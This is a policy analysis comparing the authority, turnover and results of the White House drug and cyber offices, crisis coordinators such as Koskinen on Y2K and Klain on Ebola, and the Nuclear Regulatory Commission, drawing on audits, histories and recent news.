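A better case for the drug office rests on the years before Trump returned. Its 2022 strategy emphasized treatment and naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and deaths started falling nationally the next year. Researchers told NPR that wider access to both had helped, along with a deal in which China agreed to restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl. The drug director's job is to coordinate the health agencies, police and diplomats involved in such efforts.

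But other agencies took the decisive steps under their own powers. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, approved naloxone for sale without a prescription. Some of the decline also began too early for the strategy to have caused it. Dasgupta's data show that overdose deaths had peaked in 25 states by the end of 2021, and in 20 more before the middle of 2023. PolitiFact describes a study in *Science* that found fentanyl became scarcer in 2023, when the purity of seized drugs also began to fall. Deaths fell in Canada too, where the American drug director has no authority. Homicides in the United States are on track to fall 46% from their 2022 peak, which suggests that the pandemic and its end caused part of the rise and fall in both homicides and overdose deaths.

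Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have not estimated how much each cause contributed to the fall in overdose deaths, according to *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026). Deaths rose in 430 of the 1,624 counties where Jennings could compare the year to March 2026 with the year before.

Earlier directors were also tempted to claim credit for falling overdose deaths. When deaths fell 4.1% in 2018, the White House credited Trump's leadership. Deaths then rose to record levels beginning in 2020, and Dasgupta cites an estimate that the pandemic and its restrictions may explain up to 49% of that year's increase. An office that takes credit when deaths fall should also accept responsibility when they rise, and if it attributes a rise to the pandemic, it should take the pandemic's end into account when deaths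 later fall.

The programs that the office runs itself provide a narrower test. With the CDC, it administers Drug-Free Communities grants, which pay local coalitions to prevent drug use among people 18 and under. ONDCP (2026) included the program in its budget request for fiscal 2027. The office has claimed since 2023 that the program is meeting its goal, but a GAO audit in June 2026 found little evidence for this, Legis1 reported, because the program does not collect the data that could show whether it is. A year earlier, the office had acknowledged that it could not show that the grants caused changes in drug use. Because it chooses which coalitions get money, it is in a better position to measure the effect of these grants than its effect on national drug deaths.

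### From a White House cyber coordinator to a statutory one

President Obama created the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2009, before there was a statutory coordinator, and three people held it. John Bolton abolished it in May 2018, a month after becoming national security adviser, when the third coordinator, Rob Joyce, returned to the National Security Agency. Bolton's staff argued that two senior officials on the National Security Council were already doing the work. They may have been right, but Congress had no say in the decision because it had not created the post.

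Congress then wrote the job into law on the advice of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. The provision was part of a defense act that Trump vetoed for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

The national cyber director advises the president on cybersecurity policy, leads implementation of the national cyber strategy, helps plan the government's response to major attacks, and reports to Congress. Congress planned for a staff of up to about 75. It first funded the office in November 2021, with $21 million in an infrastructure law, four months after the first director started.

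The director reviews agencies' cybersecurity budget proposals and advises the agency heads whether they fit the strategy. Agencies don't have to change their submissions, and the law doesn't provide for the director to certify or decertify them. The act leaves each agency's operational powers unchanged and bars the director from steering criminal investigations or military cyber operations. The director has no regulatory power over companies, which own most of the networks at risk.

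The national cyber director has also had rivals inside the White House. President Biden appointed a deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology in January 2021, months before the first director took office.

### Who has led the cyber office

| Period | In charge | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to February 2023 | Chris Inglis | Confirmed |
| February to December 2023 | Kemba Walden for most of the period | Acting |
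| December 2023 to January 2025 | Harry Coker | Confirmed |
| January to August 2025 | No confirmed director | Vacant |
| August 2025 to November 2026 | Sean Cairncross | Confirmed |
| A few days in November 2026 | Kirsten Davies | Acting |
| Since late November 2026 | Jay Clayton | Acting |

The three confirmed national cyber directors stayed about 16 months on average, compared with roughly two years for White House coordinators and 3.9 years for a recent associate commissioner. The post lacked a confirmed holder for about 17 of its first 65 months. In June 2023, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) listed the vacancy among the obstacles to carrying out the national strategy, which the administration had issued that March, just after Inglis left.

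Accounts conflict on the latest departure, that of National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate*, described it as amicable, citing two sources who said that he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving early enough for the Senate to confirm a successor before the majority changed in January. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, reported that he had lost favor after clashing with other officials over AI security. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, wrote that the president's chief of staff, Stephen Miller, had reportedly pushed for his exit on the ground that Cairncross lacked the credentials. These accounts could all be partly true. If Geller and Matishak are right, Senate confirmation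 did not protect Cairncross from colleagues who were closer to the president. His head of policy had already left in June and later joined OpenAI.

Trump first made Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, acting director of the cyber office. Within days he decided to nominate her for the permanent job, and Clayton took over in the meantime, Matishak (2026) reported on November 23 in *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*. Her nomination had gone to the Senate by December 1, according to Webindia123's *Trump sends 10 nominations to Senate* (2026). Clayton now runs the cyber office on top of his intelligence and AI duties, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. Combining the jobs may make it easier for the three offices to agree, but Clayton can give each only part of his week. By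 statute, the drug office's director cannot hold any other federal position.

### The argument over outcome measures

The cyber office's main product under Biden was the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, followed by an implementation plan that July. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (February 2024) judged the two documents against six characteristics of a good national strategy. They had four, including a clear purpose and a definition of the problem, but were weak on cost estimates and outcome-oriented performance measures.

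An outcome measure tracks whether the problem is shrinking. The implementation plan instead gave each initiative milestones and expected completion dates. An office can therefore complete its initiatives on time, for example by publishing a guide for water utilities, without learning whether attackers now break into fewer utilities.

The office's staff told GAO that it was not yet realistic to develop outcome measures, and CyberScoop summarized the office's reply as saying that such measures don't really exist in cybersecurity. The staff had a point, because the number of reported attacks can rise while the actual number falls. If 1,000 serious attacks happen in one year and companies report 20% of them, the official count is 200. If 800 happen the next year but a new rule raises reporting to 50%, the count doubles to 400. If Congress judged the office's director by that count, the director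 would have a reason to discourage reporting.

GAO, however, thought measures were feasible for particular initiatives and did not ask for one national score. It suggested incident alerts as one place to start. For example, the office could measure how soon after a first attack a warning reaches other likely targets, even if it did not know how many attacks go unreported. GAO had the stronger argument, because the difficulty of measuring everything does not explain why the office measured no outcomes at all.

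SC Magazine's *GAO calls for improved implementation of national cybersecurity plan* reports that the office accepted the recommendation on outcome measures but rejected the one on costs because of the complexities of the budget process. This was a small shift from September 2023, when GAO asked for outcome measures for eight initiatives on sharing threat information and the office agreed with the finding but not with the recommendation.

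GAO reviewed both sets of recommendations again in 2025, after the administration had changed. In March 2026 the cyber office issued a new seven-page strategy, in which it promises to defeat attackers before they get into American networks and to modernize federal systems. A strategy that short has little room for costs or measures, so any answer to GAO would have to come in an implementation plan. The drug office's first strategy under Trump had the same weakness. Auditors could do little in either case, because GAO can only recommend changes. Congress can hold a hearing, but it cannot write an office's strategy either.

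### The two offices compared

| | Drug office | Cyber office |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over agencies | Writes the strategy, notifies agencies and Congress of departures from it, can require temporary transfers of staff | Advises the president and leads work on the strategy, but cannot change an agency's operations |
| Control of other agencies' budgets | Certifies requests, approves larger shifts of money, can issue fund control notices | Reviews proposals and advises agency heads |
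| Turnover | No confirmed director for about 45 of 119 months since January 2017 | No confirmed director for about 17 of its first 65 months; confirmed directors averaged 16 months |
| Auditors' main criticism | No strategy in 2017 or 2018, and later ones without targets or an evaluation plan | No outcome measures or cost estimates |
| Measured results | Overdose deaths about five times the 1999 rate at their peak, then down 40% by April 2026, for disputed reasons | No outcome data |

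The drug office has far more power on paper than the cyber office, but auditors have judged it no more favorably. That is weak evidence against the value of budget power, because the drug office is also much older and works on a different problem. It does suggest that the statute was not what held the drug office back in 2017 and 2018, when it had the same powers as in other years but nobody in a position to use them fully.

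Both offices have lasted better than the cyber post Obama created in 2009, which a new national security adviser ended. The drug office has outlasted several long vacancies, and the cyber office has survived a change of party and the departure of three directors. An act of Congress seems to keep an office in existence but not to keep its leadership positions filled.

### What certification achieves when OMB can overrule it

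The law lets OMB ignore a certification, so any effect certification has must come about by other means, most clearly by giving congressional committees information. The executive branch normally keeps agencies' requests confidential until the president's budget comes out, so that everyone then defends the same numbers. When the drug director decertifies a request, however, the committees receive the director's statement of what the agency should have asked for. A committee that wants more money for drug treatment can then quote the president's own drug director in support. In the bargaining model, this increases the agency's loss from a public defeat.

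Certification also moves the argument over money earlier. An agency that expects a formal objection may add some of the money the drug office wants beforehand, which agencies did not do when guidance came too late. A list of refusals would not show this effect. The drug office did not refuse certification in the nine years before 1997, which could mean that agencies were giving it what it wanted or that its directors were signing whatever came in.

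The director serves at the president's pleasure, which limits both effects. A director can safely decertify a budget while the president is still undecided, as McCaffrey did, but one who complains to Congress after the president has sided with OMB is likely to lose the job. Certification therefore helps when an agency neglects the president's priorities, but does almost nothing when the president does not care about the problem.

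The cyber office gets leverage in another way, by working with OMB. Each summer from 2022 until the Biden administration ended, its director and OMB issued joint memos telling agencies which cybersecurity investments to prioritize in their budgets. Agencies took the memos seriously because OMB would review their submissions. The director gives up the ability to object in public in exchange for a partner that can change agencies' budgets. This works only while OMB is willing, but a director who is fighting OMB is unlikely to get much from certifying budgets either.

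Budget records could show which office's review method shifts more money. The law requires the drug office to keep a copy of every written finding that a request is adequate or inadequate. Comparing those findings with each agency's first request, its submission to OMB and the president's final budget would show how much of each recommended increase remained at each stage. A similar comparison would be possible for the cyber office's reviews if it kept the same records.

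## Case histories of crisis coordinators

The drug and cyber directors run permanent offices that Congress created. Most people whom newspapers call czars have held temporary posts that a president set up for one emergency. The two best-known successes among coordinators, on the Year 2000 computer problem and on Ebola, came from these temporary posts.

### The wartime coordinators

Franklin Roosevelt's production chiefs in the Second World War had more legal authority than later White House coordinators, and according to Relyea's testimony, they used it in different ways. In January 1941 Roosevelt set up an Office of Production Management under two heads, William Knudsen of General Motors and the union leader Sidney Hillman, but kept for himself many of the powers they needed. A year later he replaced it with a War Production Board under Donald Nelson, an executive at the retailer Sears,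 Roebuck. Nelson had authority over almost everything on the home front except prices, and he could issue directives to every agency that bought war supplies.

Nelson gave up much of that authority. He delegated a good part of the job to his deputy and baffled colleagues by turning down Roosevelt's offer to put a new manpower agency under the board. When a rubber shortage threatened the war effort, Roosevelt appointed a rubber director, and Nelson let him exercise the board's powers over rubber. By May 1943, a Senate committee under Harry Truman was calling discussion of the board's legal authority "mere pedantry" because the board had not used it.

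James Byrnes did better. He left the Supreme Court in October 1942 to run wage and price policy, and in May 1943 he took over the new Office of War Mobilization, which could settle disputes between agencies and give them binding directives. He kept his staff small and left planning and operations to the agencies. His office was in the East Wing of the White House, and Roosevelt often showed confidence in him, so officials treated his decisions as the president's.

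A former member of Byrnes's staff judged the office a success, and a biographer credits Byrnes with moving the country to a war economy without the inflation of earlier wars. Some of that credit belongs to the price controls Congress had authorized, and prices jumped when the controls ended in 1946. Byrnes also took over after the hardest part of converting factories to war work was done. Still, Nelson had comparable formal powers and achieved much less with them. Gulick thought the wartime czars' great advantage was "simplicity of mission", because they, their staffs and the public all knew what they were trying to do.

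### Four later crises

| | Energy | AIDS | Year 2000 | Ebola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | John Love, then William Simon | Kristine Gebbie, then Patsy Fleming and Sandra Thurman | John Koskinen | Ron Klain |
| Mandate | Energy policy across agencies; for Simon, also fuel allocation | Federal AIDS policy | Preparing federal computers and pressing others to prepare theirs | The response at home and in West Africa |
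| Access to the president | Little for Love, strong for Simon | Limited | Assistant to the president | Obama's personal choice |
| Staff and money | Few staff for Love, a large office for Simon | Small staff; health agencies held the money | Small council; agencies spent $8.5 billion | Existing agency teams; emergency funds from Congress |
| Time in post | About five months each | About a year for Gebbie | About two years | Under four months |
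| Result | Gasoline lines, then recovery | Deaths rose until 1995, then fell by more than half | Very few failures | Four US diagnoses; steep fall in Liberia's cases |
| Main rival explanation | The end of the oil embargo | New drugs | Repairs that would have happened anyway, or an exaggerated threat | Health agencies and West Africans' own measures |

John Love, whom the Congressional Research Service names as an early energy czar, left office as governor of Colorado in mid-1973 to direct a new White House energy office and coordinate energy policy across the agencies. Arab producers cut off oil shipments to the United States that October, while the Watergate scandal was taking up President Nixon's time. Love resigned in early December, saying it had been hard even to get the president's attention.

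His successor, Simon, was the deputy Treasury secretary and had Nixon's public support. He also had broader powers over oil than Love. A law of November 1973 required the president to allocate oil products and control their prices, and Nixon delegated the job to Simon's office. Drivers still waited in long lines for gasoline that winter. The lines shrank in the spring as the embargo ended, so it is hard to credit Simon with the recovery. The allocation rules probably made the shortage worse. They distributed fuel according to past use, which left some cities short while other places had plenty. Many economists blame the rules for the lines, and Simon later called the system a disaster.

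Simon left in May 1974 to become Treasury secretary, and Congress replaced his office with a statutory agency, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy. In *Czars in the White House*, Vaughn and Villalobos (2015) call this the "gradual institutionalization" of energy policy.

"Founding and Fumbling the AIDS Czar" is a chapter on President Clinton's AIDS coordinators. Clinton promised during his 1992 campaign to appoint a coordinator, and in June 1993 he chose Kristine Gebbie, a former head of Washington State's health department. Activists had hoped for someone who could direct research and budgets, but Gebbie had a small staff and the health agencies controlled the programs. She left after about a year under heavy criticism.

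American AIDS deaths peaked at about 50,000 in 1995, and the death rate from HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, almost halved in 1997 alone. Thurman became coordinator that year. The main difference between her term and Gebbie's was the arrival of combination drug treatment, which depended on researchers, drug companies and the Food and Drug Administration, so judging the two coordinators by deaths would unfairly favor Thurman.

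A dispute over needle exchanges is a better measure of the AIDS office's influence. In April 1998 the health secretary concluded that giving drug users clean needles reduced HIV infections without encouraging drug use. Clinton kept the ban on federal money for needle exchanges anyway. Barry McCaffrey, the drug director and a cabinet member, had argued against lifting it.

### Koskinen and the Year 2000 problem

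Programmers had long saved space by storing years as two digits, so many computers might read 2000 as 1900. Senator Robert Bennett asked Clinton in November 1997 to appoint a czar for the problem, according to a U.S. Senate committee's account. On February 4, 1998, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order and chose Koskinen, a former deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to chair it.

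Koskinen had to oversee the agencies' repairs, speak for the government, work with the states and encourage private companies to act, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). Clinton's goal was to prevent disruption to any critical federal system, and he told agency heads to give the work their highest priority. In May 1997 OMB had rated 21% of the critical systems at the 24 main agencies as ready. By December 1999 the figure was 99.9%.

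Little went wrong on January 1, 2000. The Pentagon lost the ability to process data from one satellite intelligence system and fully restored it two days later. A wind-shear warning system for aircraft failed at eight sites for about two hours. Medicare contractors received at least 50,000 claims with dates of 1900 or 2099.

Koskinen can't take credit for the whole rise from 21%, because that figure dates from nine months before his appointment, when OMB had just begun to demand quarterly progress reports. Congressional committees also held more than 100 hearings in four years, and the Energy Department said one House subcommittee's report cards got the attention of senior managers. OMB called the technicians the "heroes" of the effort.

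Koskinen's own contribution is easier to see outside the federal government. Many companies were afraid to share what they learned in testing because competitors might benefit or customers might sue. The council set up more than 25 working groups, one for each part of the economy, and brought in over 250 organizations. Congress helped in October 1998 by passing a law that limited companies' legal risk when they disclosed such information. Electric companies then held regional conferences on faulty chips and how to test them. The council also worked with the United Nations, whose first meeting of national coordinators drew about 120 countries.

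The council closed at the end of March 2000, after a last check on leap-day problems, as Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported.

### Did countries that spent little do just as well?

Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug was wasted. He is an Australian economist who had doubted the threat before 2000. His best example is Italy, where the official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and neither country had serious failures.

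Quiggin also pointed out that many organizations had started their 2000 fiscal year during 1999 without serious trouble. He thought most organizations should have waited to see what broke and then repaired it, except in a few systems that could not stop even briefly.

Koskinen gave two replies in an interview that the Office of International Information Programs published as *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). The first was that many countries used little digital equipment. Quiggin accepted this for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy. The second was that late starters learned from early ones. For example, engineers had feared that elevators would stop, but they found after about a year of testing that this would not happen, so late starters could ignore elevators. Quiggin answered that Australia should then have waited too. That may be right for Australia, but some country had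 to test the elevators first, and the United States was the obvious candidate because it had a quarter of the world's computers.

Another reply is that Italy did more than it appeared to. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reported on a conference of Year 2000 managers held that January. Italy appointed a coordinator in late 1998, but he had no office, staff or budget for several months. When he began checking with the main utilities, they told him the problem was fixed. Multinational companies had apparently been working with them for some time without anyone telling the government. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* says the £1.6 million that critics gave as Italy's spending paid only for running the coordinating body. That figure comes from the Gartner Group, a consulting firm that advised clients on the problem and had an interest in defending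 the expense.

Umpleby's account defends the repairs well but weakens the case for the coordinator. If companies repaired Italy's power stations before its government had organized itself, American companies would probably have repaired theirs without a White House council. Koskinen's strongest claims to credit are therefore the repair of the government's own computers, since no competitor or customer would have punished an agency for being late, and the information that the council helped companies exchange.

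Quiggin's case is stronger on embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and alarms. Experts had projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The senators still thought the country's estimated $100 billion in spending was justified, given what people knew in 1998. But neither the American nor the Australian government compared the costs with the benefits afterward.

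A coordinator whose goal is no failures also has little reason to save money. Koskinen told his interviewer that a company whose systems crashed could hardly excuse itself by pointing to its savings. The same was true of him, since he would have been responsible for any big failure. When nothing fails, the public cannot tell whether the spending was necessary.

### Klain and Ebola

Ebola had been spreading in West Africa for months when a patient died of it in Dallas in October 2014. On October 17 Obama named Klain, a lawyer and former chief of staff to two vice presidents, as Ebola response coordinator. Klain had no medical background, and the White House press secretary said the administration had wanted "an implementation expert", according to The Daily Signal's *Meet the New Ebola Czar*. He joined as a special government employee, a category limited to 130 days, Fortune (2014) reported.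 He left on February 13, 2015.

The best evidence on Klain's work comes from an outside review of the health department's response, the *Report of the Independent Panel* (2016) by the Independent Panel on the HHS Ebola Response. The panel, which interviewed more than 200 people, found that before he arrived, nobody had clear instructions for running the foreign and domestic responses together. In May the White House had asked a health department office to coordinate, and by August the government's foreign aid agency was leading the work in West Africa. The panel concluded that Klain's appointment aligned the agencies' efforts.

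Klain relied mainly on meetings. Klain (2015) recalled in *Ex-Ebola Czar Ron Klain* that every Friday he brought officials from all the agencies involved to the White House Situation Room to settle problems face to face. He made lower-level teams do the same, including the customs officers and doctors who had to screen arriving passengers together.

Better coordination does not mean that Klain stopped the disease. Doctors diagnosed four people with Ebola in the United States, two who had caught it in West Africa and two nurses who had cared for the Dallas patient. Three of the diagnoses came before Klain started work on October 22, and the fourth came the next day. Nobody caught Ebola in the country while he held the job, but with numbers this small, that is weak evidence that he made a difference. Even if two more infections had been expected without him, there would have been about a 14%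 chance of none.

The plan that protected the United States came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Officials had been trying to prepare some 500,000 health care facilities for a possible Ebola patient. Tom Frieden, the CDC's director, proposed instead to track the roughly 1,200 people who had been in West Africa in the previous 21 days and to send any who fell ill to a few prepared hospitals. The CDC announced the monitoring on Klain's first day. Klain helped put the plan into practice and gives Frieden the credit for it.

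Klain's judgment probably mattered most when he turned ideas down. Scientists warned him that flu patients would overwhelm emergency rooms because their symptoms resembled those of Ebola, and they wanted a crash program to develop an instant test. He answered that doctors could ask patients whether they had been in West Africa in the past three weeks. Officials also proposed tracking bracelets for travelers, but the government gave travelers cellphones and cheap thermometers instead. A coordinator who sees the whole problem can stop an agency from spending too much to solve one part of it. Nobody seems to have done this often on the Year 2000 problem.

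In Liberia, new cases fell from hundreds a week to fewer than five by late February 2015. Klain gave most of the credit to West Africans, health workers and responders on the ground. Lofa County, which the press described as the center of the epidemic, had largely ended its outbreak while the international response was still growing.

The American military built 11 Ebola treatment centers in Liberia, which treated 28 patients, according to Stars and Stripes. All but one opened after December 22, when cases had already fallen steeply. Many officials thought cheap measures by Liberians had done much more than the centers, according to the *New York Times* article excerpted in KFF's *With Many U.S.-Built Ebola Treatment Units Empty, Health Officials Draw Lessons*. Klain did not choose the military effort, which Obama had ordered in September, but he told an interviewer that opening treatment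 centers faster had been one of his priorities (BRINK's *Inside the U.S. Fight to End Ebola*), so part of his effort went to speeding up the wrong measure.

The number of American hospitals ready to treat Ebola rose from three to 48, and this increase is easier to connect to the federal effort. Klain expected some of the 48 to drop out because drills and new equipment require money every year.

Ron Klain, the White House Ebola response coordinator, had no authority over the states. In his first week, the governors of New York and New Jersey ordered quarantines stricter than federal health officials advised. *The Ebola Outbreak of 2013–2014*, a critical review from the Heritage Foundation, recommended giving the leaders of such a response a statutory mandate and using one structure for every kind of emergency.

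### The verdict on presidents' czars

Vaughn and Villalobos assessed Obama's czars in 2012, before the Ebola crisis. They found about as many successes as failures, so their conclusion that the costs exceeded the benefits depends on how heavily they weighed the political costs. They thought resistance to czars had grown so strong that using them was no longer practical, at least in such a high-profile way.

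A Congressional Research Service survey quotes John Podesta on the need for a strong central place in the White House, but his argument is not evidence that one gets results. He was also defending an arrangement he had helped set up. The survey quotes an expert on government organization who thinks czars are a shortcut for presidents who do not want to build up the institutions around them.

Podesta's claim and Vaughn and Villalobos's verdict can both be right, because a president may need somebody to settle disputes between agencies and still be worse off for announcing a czar. Klain took a quieter approach in his first week, for which critics also attacked him. He appeared in public once, while health officials and Obama spoke for the government, according to the Reuters story excerpted in KFF's *U.S. Ebola Coordinator Klain Keeps Low Profile, Reuters Reports*.

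Vaughn and Villalobos's 2015 book is more sympathetic, presenting czars as a way for presidents to cope with partisan conflict and a complicated government. Andrew Rudalevige, another scholar of the presidency, praised it for treating czars as "means to a laudable end" (Vaughn and Villalobos). The book has chapters on energy, drugs, AIDS and the war on terror but none on the Year 2000 problem, and leaving out Koskinen's work on it probably makes czars look less effective than they have been.

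### Which conditions survive without an end date

Koskinen had a fixed deadline, a measurable goal, the president's support and agencies that already had the power to repair their own computers. Klain had no fixed date, but everyone would know when the epidemic was over, and he called the number of people with Ebola "a very clear and simple metric". Byrnes had a war to win and Roosevelt's support. Love lacked the president's attention, and the AIDS coordinators had no deadline. Simon had power and support but no good measure of whether his rules were working.

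These are only a few cases, and a problem with a deadline and a clear goal may be easier to solve under any arrangement. Italy's utilities faced the same deadline as America's and met it with almost no help from their coordinator. These conditions therefore predict where a coordinator will look successful better than they measure how much he adds.

John Koskinen, the White House Y2K coordinator, had a fixed deadline, and every agency head who ignored him risked public embarrassment on January 1, 2000. A technology that keeps developing has no such date, so an agency can put off a coordinator's request until the president has turned to something else. AIDS had no end date either, and the White House AIDS office changed leaders every few years.

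Temporary posts also leave little behind unless Congress acts. After the Year 2000 effort, GAO suggested a permanent chief information officer for the federal government. A 2002 law created an office at OMB with most of the functions GAO had in mind, according to GAO's record of the recommendation. After Ebola, Obama's staff set up a White House office for pandemics without a statute. In May 2018, John Bolton merged it into other offices and abolished the cyber coordinator's post.

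Because agencies had first listed their critical systems, Koskinen, the Y2K coordinator, could report that 99.9% of them were ready. Nobody can list every way a new technology might do harm, but a coordinator could still measure progress on part of the problem, such as how many federal computers have replaced a weak form of encryption. A coordinator could also run the response to a single accident and then leave.

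The choice between a coordinator and a commission probably depends most on whether some agency already has the necessary powers. The CDC could track travelers, and each department could repair its own software, so Klain and Koskinen mainly had to get people to use the authority they had. If no agency can inspect a new technology or stop its sale, a coordinator can bring agencies together, but none of them will be able to act.

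## Case histories of federal commissions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has legal powers of its own, while Klain and Koskinen had to rely on those of other agencies. No company can build or run a commercial reactor without an NRC license, and the agency's inspectors work full-time at every operating nuclear plant. A five-seat commission has led the agency for half a century, supported by a large staff of engineers. Its record is the best American evidence of what a commission with strong powers over one hazardous technology can do. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) also has five seats, but its powers are weaker and it has several times had too few members to use them.

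### How the NRC began

From 1954, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had the conflicting jobs of promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. Congress abolished the agency in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, gave research and development to another agency, and created the NRC to regulate. The new commission opened in January 1975 and took over the old one's regulatory staff.

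Four years later the country had its worst commercial reactor accident. On March 28, 1979, minor equipment failures at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania confused the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. President Carter appointed a temporary 12-member commission to investigate. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, chaired it, and the other members included a governor, a union president, a nuclear engineer and a resident of the nearest town. They took more than 150 formal depositions and finished in six months. *The Need for Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979) recommended abolishing the five-member NRC.

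### Why the Kemeny Commission wanted one administrator

The Kemeny Commission found that the 1974 split of the Atomic Energy Commission had not changed the regulators' attitudes. A serving member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

The NRC had also missed warnings. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted the emergency cooling during a similar failure, without serious consequences. In 1978 an NRC inspector tried for about five months to get his superiors to act on the incident. He then used the agency's open-door policy to go directly to two commissioners, who met him a week before the accident at Three Mile Island and thought his complaint deserved more study.

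The investigators blamed much of this on the agency's leadership. The commissioners were unsure of their role. They had adopted strict rules against discussing licensing cases with key staff so that they could judge impartially, but they decided only about a quarter of the cases themselves. The large offices below them shared little information with one another. The investigators also doubted that five equal members could manage an emergency.

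The Kemeny Commission recommended that a single administrator from outside the agency run the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff and organization. The administrator would serve a long term that did not coincide with the president's, but the president could end it at any time. Groups would check the agency's work and judge disputed licenses. A committee of up to 15 people would examine the agency's performance and report to the president and Congress. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of part-time outside experts, would gain the right to intervene in licensing hearings and demand formal answers. An appeal board would decide disputed licenses, and the administrator could not overrule it.

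The report makes a strong case that nobody was running the NRC, but a weaker case that a single administrator would have prevented the accident. Shortly before the accident, the main inspector for the damaged reactor finished an inspection by reading records and interviewing employees, without physically examining any equipment. License applicants had to analyze accidents with one failure but not those with two independent failures. An administrator could have kept both practices. The experience of the inspector who worried about Davis-Besse could support either side, because his managers ignored him and two commissioners listened, but too late.

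### What Carter did instead

Carter agreed with the diagnosis but kept the commission. His reorganization plan, which the U.S. Code (1980) prints with his messages to Congress, divided the work according to whether it needed discussion. The five members still set policy, made rules and decided individual cases, all by majority vote. The chairman became the chief executive and spokesman, and the agency's top manager now reported to him. In an emergency he could act for the whole commission, but he had to follow policies it had approved and report to it afterward.

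GAO supported the plan. It thought the NRC had been complacent in its first five years, and that a commission was better for deciding policy and a strong chairman better for daily operations, according to GAO's *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980* (1980). Some commissioners worried that the chairman would control what they learned. Carter then amended the plan to require the chairman to keep them "fully and currently informed" and to give them a vote on four more senior appointments.

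In 2011 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found that Chairman Gregory Jaczko had acted within his authority but had not been forthcoming with his colleagues while he wound down the review of a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The other four commissioners, two from each party, complained to the White House that October, and Jaczko resigned the next year. A 1980 rule requiring the chairman to keep the commissioners fully informed could not guarantee that he would, but they were able to recognize the problem and protest together.

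The NRC's rules, reproduced on FindLaw, still give the chairman "ultimate authority" in an emergency at a licensed plant. No American reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, so nobody knows how well this arrangement would work in one.

### The NRC's safety and speed

The long period without another meltdown is the best evidence that the NRC has been effective, but the agency shares the credit with the industry. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and raise standards, and companies trained their operators much better. The NRC also expanded its resident inspector program, which had begun in 1978.

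Resident inspectors have not caught everything. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the same Ohio plant, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the cooling water. The previous autumn, NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of December, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced that decision. Having inspectors on site and the power to close the plant was not enough, because agency managers hesitated to use that power.

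Critics have complained at least as often that the NRC is slow. In 2012 it licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, almost four years after the application. They were the first reactors it had approved for construction since 1978. Jaczko cast the only vote against, because he wanted a binding promise of safety changes after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. The 34-year gap is weak evidence that the NRC is slow, because high costs and slow growth in demand for electricity had stopped companies from ordering reactors, and for most of that time the agency had hardly any applications to decide.

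### The NRC in 2025 and 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025, directing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. In June he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a cause.

The NRC then sped up. On November 9, 2026, it issued a construction permit for four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, on an 18-month schedule, according to Simon August's *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* (2026). It was the third advanced reactor project the agency cleared for construction that year. The staff finished the safety review a month early, which an agency spokeswoman credited to a core team of technical experts and close work with the applicant. The permit does not allow the plant to operate, and Dow has not decided whether to build it.

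These permits show that a commission can work quickly. The NRC kept its five seats and voting rules, so the old delays must have come mostly from something else, such as its review methods or a lack of deadlines. No one will know for years whether the faster reviews are as careful, because a mistake would show up only after a company had built and run the reactor.

In a letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, members of Congress counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They questioned whether the agency had studied the combined effect on safety. Their main concern in the letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, was a proposal to drop the requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on fixed thresholds instead.

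The agency also decided in November to narrow the work of its outside safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Under the new rule, the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues such as novel designs, Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported. The Kemeny Commission had thought the committee need not review every application. But it wanted the committee to choose its own cases and to have more staff and stronger rights in hearings, whereas the new rule comes from the agency that the committee is supposed to check.

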